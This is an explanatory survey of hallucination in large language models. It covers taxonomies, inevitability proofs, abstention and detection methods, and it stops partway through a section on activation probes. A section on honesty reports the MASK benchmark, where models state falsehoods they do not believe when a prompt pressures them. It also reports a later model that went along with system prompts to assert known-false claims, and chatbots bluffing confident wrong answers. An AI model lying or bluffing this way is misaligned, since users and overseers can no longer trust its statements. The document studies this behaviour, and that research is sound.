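# Hallucination in Large Language Models: Definitions, Causes, Detection, Reduction and the Claim That It Is Inevitable

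## What counts as a hallucination, and how does it differ from a lie?

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a fluent output that is false, or that the model's source or prompt does not support. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three chatbots in November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials are not PGGB, and said it was listed on a stock exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

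Four terms help to describe what happened. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which developers train it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns that predictor into an assistant, for example by training it on human ratings of its answers. Abstention is declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know", which none of the three chatbots did. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

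Nobody disputes that the PGGB answers are hallucinations. Other cases are harder to classify, and Brunello (2026) still finds no single definition in the literature. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers wrote their definitions with different tasks in mind.

### Three surveys and their schemes

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed systems that mostly turn one thing into another: a long article into a summary, a table into prose, a Chinese sentence into an English one. In such tasks there is a source to check against, and they define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They divide it in two:

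- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, the source dates US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021.
- An extrinsic hallucination is something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a sentence about Chinese vaccine trials in a summary of an article that never mentions them.

Ji and colleagues note that extrinsic hallucinations are "not always erroneous", since the added information may be true and even useful as background. They therefore distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with facts about the world), which some earlier work had not clearly separated. Tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended dialogue, where a system also has to be engaging.

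A person who asks a chatbot about PGGB supplies no source. Ji and colleagues had already noticed this problem in question answering, where hallucination had no standard definition yet and researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the "source". Once general-purpose chatbots arrived, this became the usual case. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey that first appeared in 2023, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the versatility of these models had broadened the old definition, and they sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with.

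Input-conflicting hallucinations depart from what the user provided, as when a summary changes a friend's name from Hill to Lucas. Context-conflicting hallucinations contradict the model's own earlier output, as when an answer about the NBA commissioner starts with Adam Silver and then switches to his predecessor, Stern. Fact-conflicting hallucinations contradict world knowledge. They get most of the research attention, partly because there is no single authoritative reference to check them against. Zhang and colleagues also count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting. They concede that this is debatable, since it includes, for example, a proposed idea for a research paper, but defend it as a clear standard that people can apply.

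*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) returns to two classes, factuality and faithfulness hallucinations, but gives facts about the world equal weight with the source. Factuality hallucinations are either contradictions or fabrications. A contradiction gets an entity wrong ("Edison invented the telephone") or gets the relation between the right entities wrong. A fabrication is a claim that nobody can check, or an overclaim that presents a subjective view as universally valid. In a faithfulness hallucination, the output departs from the user's instruction, departs from the supplied context, or is logically inconsistent with itself.

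### One bridge, and van Deemter's objection

Suppose an article gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. One summary gives 1923. Another gives 1932 and adds that the bridge carries a railway, which is true but appears nowhere in the article. It helps to add a further summary, which gives 1932 and adds that the bridge carries a canal, which is false and also absent from the article. Assuming that the article has the year right, the schemes sort them like this:

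| Summary | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1923 | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting and fact-conflicting | Fails on faithfulness and factuality |
| Opened in 1932, carries a railway (true) | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting | Fails on faithfulness only |
| Opened in 1932, carries a canal (false) | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting and fact-conflicting | Fails on faithfulness and factuality |

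(The "input-conflicting" label for additions follows a case in Zhang and colleagues' survey, where a model named a Japanese temple that the user's text about Steve Jobs never mentioned.)

The railway summary is extrinsic and unfaithful, yet factual. Whether it is a bad summary depends on who wanted it and why. It is more worrying that Ji's scheme gives the railway and canal summaries the same label, although only the canal summary would mislead a reader about the bridge.

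Van Deemter (2024) argues in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* that definitions of hallucination group together errors that carry different risks. In his example, a system must describe a cheap Italian restaurant. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" keeps all the input information but adds "veggie", while "a veggie restaurant" makes the same addition and also omits the cuisine and price. Ji and colleagues' definitions class both as extrinsic hallucinations. Dušek and Kasner's scheme, based on hallucination and omission, separates these two but puts "a veggie restaurant" in the same category as "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts the input.

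His repair borrows logical consequence. Write $input \models output$ when the output follows from the input. If each follows from the other, they match. If only $input \models output$ holds, the output is too weak and has left something out; if only $output \models input$ holds, it is too strong and has added something. If neither holds, one further check, whether $input \models \neg output$, separates a contradiction from a statement that is merely independent of the input. (He splits the classes again to catch outputs that are empty truisms or contradict themselves.)

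This is tidier, but it does not separate the railway from the canal either, because, as van Deemter acknowledges, his analysis does not consider whether the output is true in the real world. The analysis also applies in full only where the task is to express everything in the input. Summaries leave things out on purpose, and an open question does not supply the content of its answer. In such cases an evaluator has to judge whether the output is true and informative enough, and van Deemter doubts that this can always be settled objectively for a political essay. The meaning of "hallucination" therefore depends on the task. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, adds that a yes-or-no label hides severity. A summary of a medical consultation that wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting could change the patient's care, while the same mistake about the patient's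 wife probably would not.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Several newer taxonomies keep the older classes but change their boundaries. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible responses that are "factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected", which covers both of Huang's classes. Cossio (2025) keeps both older splits but redefines extrinsic as inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Under that definition, the true railway claim is no longer an extrinsic hallucination. Two studies that report "extrinsic hallucination" rates may therefore be measuring different things.

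Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that evaluators state the assumptions they usually leave implicit. Their example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, but a question-answering researcher might not. Under their definition, an evaluator must specify a reference world $W$ (what counts as true), a view of that world (which part is relevant to the input) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). A truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ then labels each claim $c$ in the response to an input $x$ as true, false or unknown, and the response contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

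In the railway case, the added claim can be false if the evaluator declares the article a complete account of the bridge. If the article is only one source among others, the claim is unknown or true, so it is not a hallucination. The definition leaves that choice to the evaluator and makes it explicit. It also extends to agents, meaning models that take actions over many steps. A fixed answer key would not work for them, because whether "the agent can see the object" is true may depend on whether the agent picked up a lamp earlier.

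*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, where "confident" means only that the response expresses no doubt. Its audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences, found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. The paper classifies confident errors by repeating the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If the model answers any variant correctly, the error is a *semantic illusion*, named after the trick question of how many animals Moses took on the ark, to which people reply "two" although they know it was Noah. If every variant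 produces a confident error, it is a *confabulation*. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agree well with labels based on thirty (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.8).

The test is practical because it needs no access to the model's internals. But as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, its labels depend on which variants are tried. One more paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. If no variant gets the answer right but one draws an "I don't know", the test counts the question as expressed uncertainty instead of hallucination, even though a user who saw only the original confident, wrong answer would probably call it a hallucination.

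### Guesses, learned falsehoods and lies

A mistake differs from a lie in whether the model represents its own statement as true, and none of these schemes uses that distinction. A false statement can arise in at least three ways. The model may lack the information and guess, as with PGGB. It may repeat a falsehood common in human writing, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Or it may represent the fact correctly but state something else in response to pressure from the prompt. All three are failures of truthfulness, which means stating what is true. But a model that sincerely repeats the mirror superstition is still honest, because honesty means stating what the model itself represents as true.

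Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, to test models for learned falsehoods. They wrote the questions so that people who hold a common misconception would answer them wrongly. A model that closely imitates human text should pick up these misconceptions, and in their tests the larger models did worse, although nearly everything else improved with size at the time. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models reversed the trend, and that most frontier models now score well on truthfulness benchmarks.

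Developers often presented truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty, but a model can score higher on them just by having more factual knowledge. MASK measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a human-written pressure prompt that gives it a reason to state something false. Separately, it gets the same question three times in neutral form, plus two related questions if it is a yes-or-no question. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. With $S$ for the statement under pressure, $B$ for the consistent neutral answer and $T$ for the truth, the model is accurate when $B = T$ and lies when $S \neq B$. On a yes-or-no question, a model that lies about a false belief therefore states the truth.

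If the neutral answers vary, the model has "no belief" and cannot lie about the point. An unstable guess about PGGB would presumably fall into this category. The measure treats beliefs as patterns of consistent answers and does not address whether a model's internal activations also carry a signal of truth.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten in their main comparison, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases; the rest were lies, evasions or cases without a stable belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). A system prompt that asked for honesty helped only somewhat, raising honesty by 12.2 percentage points for one small Llama 2 model and 8.8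 for a larger one.

"Lie" may not be the right word, because Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in the model. When they followed up GPT-4o's responses with a question that removed the pressure, its reports of whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases, which is decent support for the word. However, according to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page, 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those on disinformation, contain an explicit request for the false position. Some of what MASK counts as lying is therefore obedience, which is still a problem for whoever reads the result, but a different one from spontaneous deceit. MASK also ignores lies of omission, such as van Deemter's example of a weather forecast that contains no false sentences but misleads its listeners by leaving out a hurricane.

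The PGGB answers also fail a broader definition of honesty. *Alignment for Honesty*, a 2024 conference paper, requires an honest model to answer what it knows and admit what it does not know. Under that definition, a confident guess is dishonest even if the model has no belief that the guess contradicts. MASK's narrower definition makes lying measurable, but measuring bluffing requires other tests.

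Scores on MASK have risen a great deal since the first results, and by September 2025 the top score on Scale AI's *MASK* (2025) leaderboard was 96%. The leaderboard's honesty score is the share of responses that are not lies, so it counts evasions and cases where the model has no belief (25–35% of responses) as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% in its ordinary mode and 82% with extended reasoning, while OpenAI's o3-mini stayed just under 50% however much reasoning it did. This fits Ren and colleagues' view that honesty depends more on developers' design and fine-tuning choices than on raw capability. Honesty also does not rise steadily from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and the later Mythos Preview 95.4%, according to hugobowne's summary of an Anthropic system card in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a successor, was less honest under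 pressure than other recent Claude models and more often went along with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false.

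## Why do language models hallucinate, and is it inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) summarises the causes of hallucination listed in surveys by Ji and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, which sort them by stage. The training data contain misinformation, bias and outdated facts, and mention many facts so rarely that a model has trouble recalling them. Training adds problems such as exposure bias, which arises because the model learns to continue human text but later has to continue its own, including its mistakes. At inference, when the model produces an answer, random sampling can pick a wrong word, or the model can give too little weight to its context.

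Developers could in principle work through such a list item by item, but it is harder to say whether any hallucination would remain afterwards. Some researchers have used statistics or the theory of computation to try to prove that it would, but their proofs support much narrower conclusions than their papers' titles suggest.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider sentences like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". No rule determines whether such a sentence is true. A model that predicts text well should still give such sentences some probability, because people write them. But if it generates them as often as people do, nearly all of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala proved that, even if the training data contain no errors, a calibrated model hallucinates such arbitrary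 facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data.

Their proof covers models that generate text without a prompt, and it does not consider abstention. Kalai and colleagues extended it to both by comparing generation with a simpler task, which is to label a given response as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this task if one counts a response as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the labelling goes badly, so does the generation:

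$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the misclassification rate on a test set that is half valid responses from the training distribution and half errors chosen uniformly at random.
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses.
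- $\delta = |p(T) - \hat p(T)|$ measures miscalibration. Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text, $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, and $T$ is the set of responses with $\hat p$ above the threshold $1/|E|$.

In the proof, the classifier wrongly accepts any error to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Each of these errors adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the misclassification rate and more than twice that to the generative error rate. The classifier also wrongly rejects valid responses to which the model gives a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Suppose these make up 30% of the training text. If $\delta$ is near zero, about 30% of the model's output must also consist of responses with probabilities this low. At most $|V|$ of them are valid, so valid responses account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total output, and the rest of the 30% consists of errors.

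For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that one can calculate. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$, and $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and $10^8$ training examples. The correction terms are then about 0.0055 and 0.0146, which leaves a floor of about 18% minus $\delta$.

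Singletons matter, even though the model could memorise them, because their share of the training data gives an estimate of how much is missing from it. If a fifth of a sample consists of items that occur once, about a fifth of further draws will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. The model has no information about a new person's birthday. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate comes close to the floor. It memorises every date in the training data. For everyone else it abstains exactly as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. In the birthday example its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

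That model could make fewer errors by abstaining more, but it would then no longer be calibrated in the sense the proof requires. Calibration here means reproducing the distribution of the training text, which is different from having confidence that matches accuracy. A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text always gives a date, its $\delta$ is 1 and the bound no longer constrains its error rate.

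The bound therefore applies mainly to pretrained models that have not been post-trained. Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small then, because whenever it is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the training loss. After post-training, $\delta$ may no longer be small. GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice test got worse after post-training, which Kalai and Vempala interpret as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. They write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

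Invented citations need another explanation. Authors and indexes list even obscure papers in several places, so references should have a low singleton rate and the bound should be close to zero. Yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their clearest example of a poor model is the old trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of". Its probabilities for "her mind" and "his mind" are therefore the same after both prompts, so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A better model would fix this error, but no model can work out an arbitrary birthday that was missing from its training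 data.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton account in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often the facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate was below the singleton rate, but miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum hallucination rate the account predicts.

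They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on synthetic biographies and disturbed the calibration on purpose by repeating some examples. For the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. The link with singletons therefore looks solid, at least in small models, but the effect of miscalibration depends on where the extra probability goes. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed this paper for the journal that published it.)

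Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is also not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They work in Kalai and Vempala's original setting and define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. All training statements are true in this setting, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Das and Srivastava proved that a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, and that more data alone cannot eliminate these hallucinations. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for lunches and birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new sums.

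### A world built to defeat the model

Xu and colleagues aim for a more general conclusion, without using probabilities. They define a formal world by a ground truth function $f$, which gives the one correct output $f(s)$ for every input string $s$. As a model $h$ trains on more examples of $f$, it passes through states $h^{[0]}, h^{[1]}, h^{[2]}$ and so on. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if every state gives a wrong output for at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs.

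The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. List every state of every model in some set as $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \hat h_2, \dots$ and every possible input as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. The corner of the resulting table might look like this, with invented answers:

| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat h_0$ | **yes** | no | yes |
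| $\hat h_1$ | yes | **yes** | no |
| $\hat h_2$ | no | no | **no** |
| Ground truth $f$ | no | no | yes |

Changing each answer on the diagonal defines $f$. State $\hat h_0$ is then wrong about $s_0$, state $\hat h_1$ is wrong about $s_1$, and so on for the whole list. No state agrees with $f$ everywhere, and three theorems follow.

- **Theorem 1** covers any set of models that a computer program could list. One such set contains all models that run in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues includes every current one. For each set there is a computable $f$ on which every state of every model hallucinates.
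- **Theorem 2** extends this to infinitely many inputs. Here $f(s_i)$ differs from the outputs of all the states $\hat h_0$ to $\hat h_i$, so $\hat h_k$ is wrong about $s_k$ and every input after it.
- **Theorem 3** covers any single computable model, because a set with one member is easy to list.

Xu and colleagues add in Corollary 1 that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. They conclude that methods that rely on the model alone, such as prompting it to reason step by step, cannot eliminate hallucination.

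They also ran experiments between December 2023 and May 2024 on two Llama and three GPT models. One task was to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. Listing them takes exponential time, so a polynomial-time model must fail once the strings are long enough. A model passed if any of three runs contained all the right strings and no others. Llama 2 failed from length 3 onward, and both GPT-4 models failed at length 7.

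In another task, the models received examples of an ordering in which a disguised symbol meant "less than", and had to judge new comparisons. All five failed at every size. Some gave contradictory answers, such as "unknown" for one comparison and "true" for its reverse.

These failures probably have little to do with the theorems. The complete answer at length 7 has 128 strings, or 896 characters, which is far below the models' limits. Xu and colleagues also tested a task that some models can provably learn, returning the $n$th character of a string. None of the five models could return the fifth character of strings with 256 or more characters, and these errors must have a more ordinary cause than the theorems. Xu and colleagues themselves conclude that the models may not have reached their theoretical limits.

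### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues argue that the formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination must be inevitable in the real world too. This step is weak because Theorem 3 shows that for every model there is some ground truth on which it hallucinates, but not that the truth about our world is one of those. The proof defines its ground truth, $f$, only by making its answers differ from the model's. Their appendix also contains a theorem in the other direction. For any set of computable functions that a program can list, some model can learn every function in the set without hallucinating, from finitely many examples.

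Their more realistic examples of what could cause errors are problems that need more computation than a model has. In first-order logic, for instance, no program can always decide whether one statement follows from another. A model cannot answer all such questions correctly, but it could say that it does not know.

Since $f(s)$ is the only correct output, the definition counts "I don't know" as a mismatch, like any other wrong answer. Yet Xu and colleagues also write that a model which never answers "will never hallucinate", and in their ordering task they counted a consistent "unknown" as a success when one of the strings was missing from the examples. They fall back on the claim that a model which answers any unseen question will hallucinate "in some formal world". That is true, but it does not matter to someone who needs correct answers only in the actual world.

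Xu and colleagues also concede that Theorem 3 does not apply to models that receive information about $f$ from outside their training examples, for instance from a database or a search engine. They call such help potentially effective but leave open how well it scales. The theorem therefore covers only models working without such help, and many chatbots now have it.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) shares the conclusion but rejects this proof. He objects that it counts every error as a hallucination and wrongly allows only one correct answer per question. He also points out that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all.

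### Infinitely many errors, almost never

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth for which every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. But they then ask how likely a user is to enter one of those inputs, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, if the number $i$ comes up with probability $(1/2)^i$ for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the chance of drawing one is about one in a million.

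Their main theorem is that some training method can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, whatever the ground truth and whatever the distribution of prompts. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every prompt has at least one acceptable answer.
- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution that the model later faces.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
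- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also needs some information about how long prompts tend to be.

The proof uses a method called Rote Memorizer, which stores the training pairs, looks up each new prompt and returns an empty string if it finds nothing. This works only if the training data cover almost every prompt that anyone is likely to type. With just 26 letters and a space, more than $10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters are possible. Suzuki and colleagues admit that the amount of data is huge, and show that such weak assumptions about language make this unavoidable.

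So this result does not show how to build a better chatbot, but it does support their main point that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is the data or the algorithm (including the computation it needs), not diagonalisation. The result is also compatible with the singleton bound. If the training data cover nearly everything people ask, few facts are singletons and the minimum hallucination rate implied by the bound falls towards zero. Real text may never reach that coverage, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once even as the dataset grows.

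### The price of abstaining

There is a much simpler way to avoid false answers. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing an early version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, the reply to the claim of inevitability is that "language models can abstain when uncertain". The post also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine. These two statements fit together, since a model can fail to answer a question without saying anything false. (Models often guess anyway, partly because common tests reward guessing.)

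OpenAI is right as a matter of logic. If Rote Memorizer returned "I don't know" instead of an empty string, and its training answers were all true, it would never output a falsehood, but it would be close to useless. Bowen Xu bases his own argument for inevitability on this problem. A system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2 instead of answering "I don't know". That requires generalising, and in an open world, where the future may not resemble the past, generalisations sometimes fail. Xu separates false memorisation, which developers can correct, from false generalisation, which they can never rule out. His argument seems right, but it applies equally to people, and it doesn't show how often a model must be wrong or whether it could signal uncertainty.

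Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the trade-off inside the model. He treats the model's components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge. He proves that when the components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can deliver all four of these properties: truthful reporting, no more confidence than the components' knowledge supports, a contribution from every relevant component, and the best answer that the knowledge allows.

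Despite the paper's title, the current version of Karpowicz's theorem is conditional, and Karpowicz says it does not prove that every model or every query must fail. The theorem establishes excess confidence relative to a chosen way of dividing up the model. An answer can have excess confidence and still be true, so this is not the same as the false or unsupported output that most researchers call hallucination.

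*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses computability theory to study abstention and the trade-off between avoiding hallucination and guaranteeing answers over a large domain. The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop, shows why some trade-off is unavoidable. No algorithm can decide this correctly for all programs, so a system that never gives a wrong answer must abstain on infinitely many of them. If it abstained on only finitely many, someone could add the missing answers by hand and solve the problem. A model can therefore avoid every false answer to questions like these, but only by abstaining on some that have a correct answer.

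## How can a hallucination be detected, and does the model know it is wrong?

A system deciding when to abstain and a person deciding which answers to check both need some way to tell which answers are likely to be false. The available methods depend on how much access the checker has to the model. Anyone can compare a finished text with outside sources. Someone who can query the model again can also check whether its answers stay the same, and someone with access to its internals can look for signs of error there.

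Most studies report a detector's performance as AUROC (or AUC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Checking claims against sources

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very useful. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. If a text contains $n$ atomic facts and a chosen source supports $s$ of them, its score is $s/n$. The summary that gives the bridge's opening year correctly but adds a canal has two atomic facts and scores 0.5. A model can raise its score by writing less, because the formula does not penalise omissions.

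SAFE, a later system, checks claims against the web instead of a fixed source. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits the text into facts, runs searches for each one and judges whether the results support it. Each step can go wrong. *VERISCORE* (2024) reports that SAFE's extraction step discarded 11% of 211 claims from five texts, and that 58% of the discarded claims were relevant. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive search snippets led SAFE to wrongly accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

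A fact-checking system can give the wrong answer even when it has the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran 293 claims through a checker built on an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. They first gave it small stores of passages that annotators had picked out as evidence, and it retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were supported or refuted, even though it had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judging model abstained. In the other 18, it reached a verdict, but the system's own validation rules overturned it.

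One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted this, but then gave the verdict "supported". A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. The checker's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when it had to search full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, and more elaborate search procedures did not recover the loss.

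A model judging without sources can rely only on what it learned in training. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a Qwen model described it as a "well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a certain character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and corrected itself only after search results named Johnny Depp. Adding more judges is of limited help because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 92 items from a medical benchmark that a specialised judging model had got wrong. They repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

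### Asking the model again

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced a way to detect hallucinations without consulting sources. They reasoned that a model's samples will tend to agree on facts it has learned and differ on details it invents. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. For each passage, the researchers drew 20 more samples from the same prompt. In the best-performing version, a language model judges whether each sample supports a given sentence, and the sentence's hallucination score is the share of samples that do not.

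This version scored 93.4 for area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 73, while GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5 at best. But on the harder task of finding the major errors in passages that were not wholly invented, comparing each sentence with the subject's Wikipedia paragraph instead of the samples raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the idea into a measure of how widely the meanings of a model's answers are spread. It has three steps:

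1. Sample several answers to the same question. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, which is the two-way test van Deemter applies to inputs and outputs. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model judges the entailment.
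3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year the bridge opened. Seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1923 and one means 1937. The semantic entropy is

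$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, however they are worded, and $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, if all ten differ in meaning.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. The grouping can still go wrong, as when a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly predicted a hallucination. It also takes a lot of computation because every question needs several answers, but *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a Bayesian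 estimate that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

The main blind spot is an error that the model repeats every time. If it has learned that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, ten answers will agree and the entropy will be 0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's standard answer and that answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and claim only to detect "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. (Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that persist through every rewording.)

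Word-level probabilities fill part of this gap. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) looked at questions where all the samples shared one meaning. On six of seven datasets, the model's median uncertainty about individual tokens (words or pieces of words) was higher when the answer was a hallucination. Combining signals can also improve detection a great deal. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, while the best combination of 31 signals scored 0.825.

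### Reading the model's activations

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To train a probe, researchers have the model answer many questions, save the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer as right or wrong. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

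$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

is close to 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change, and reading a new answer costs almost nothing.

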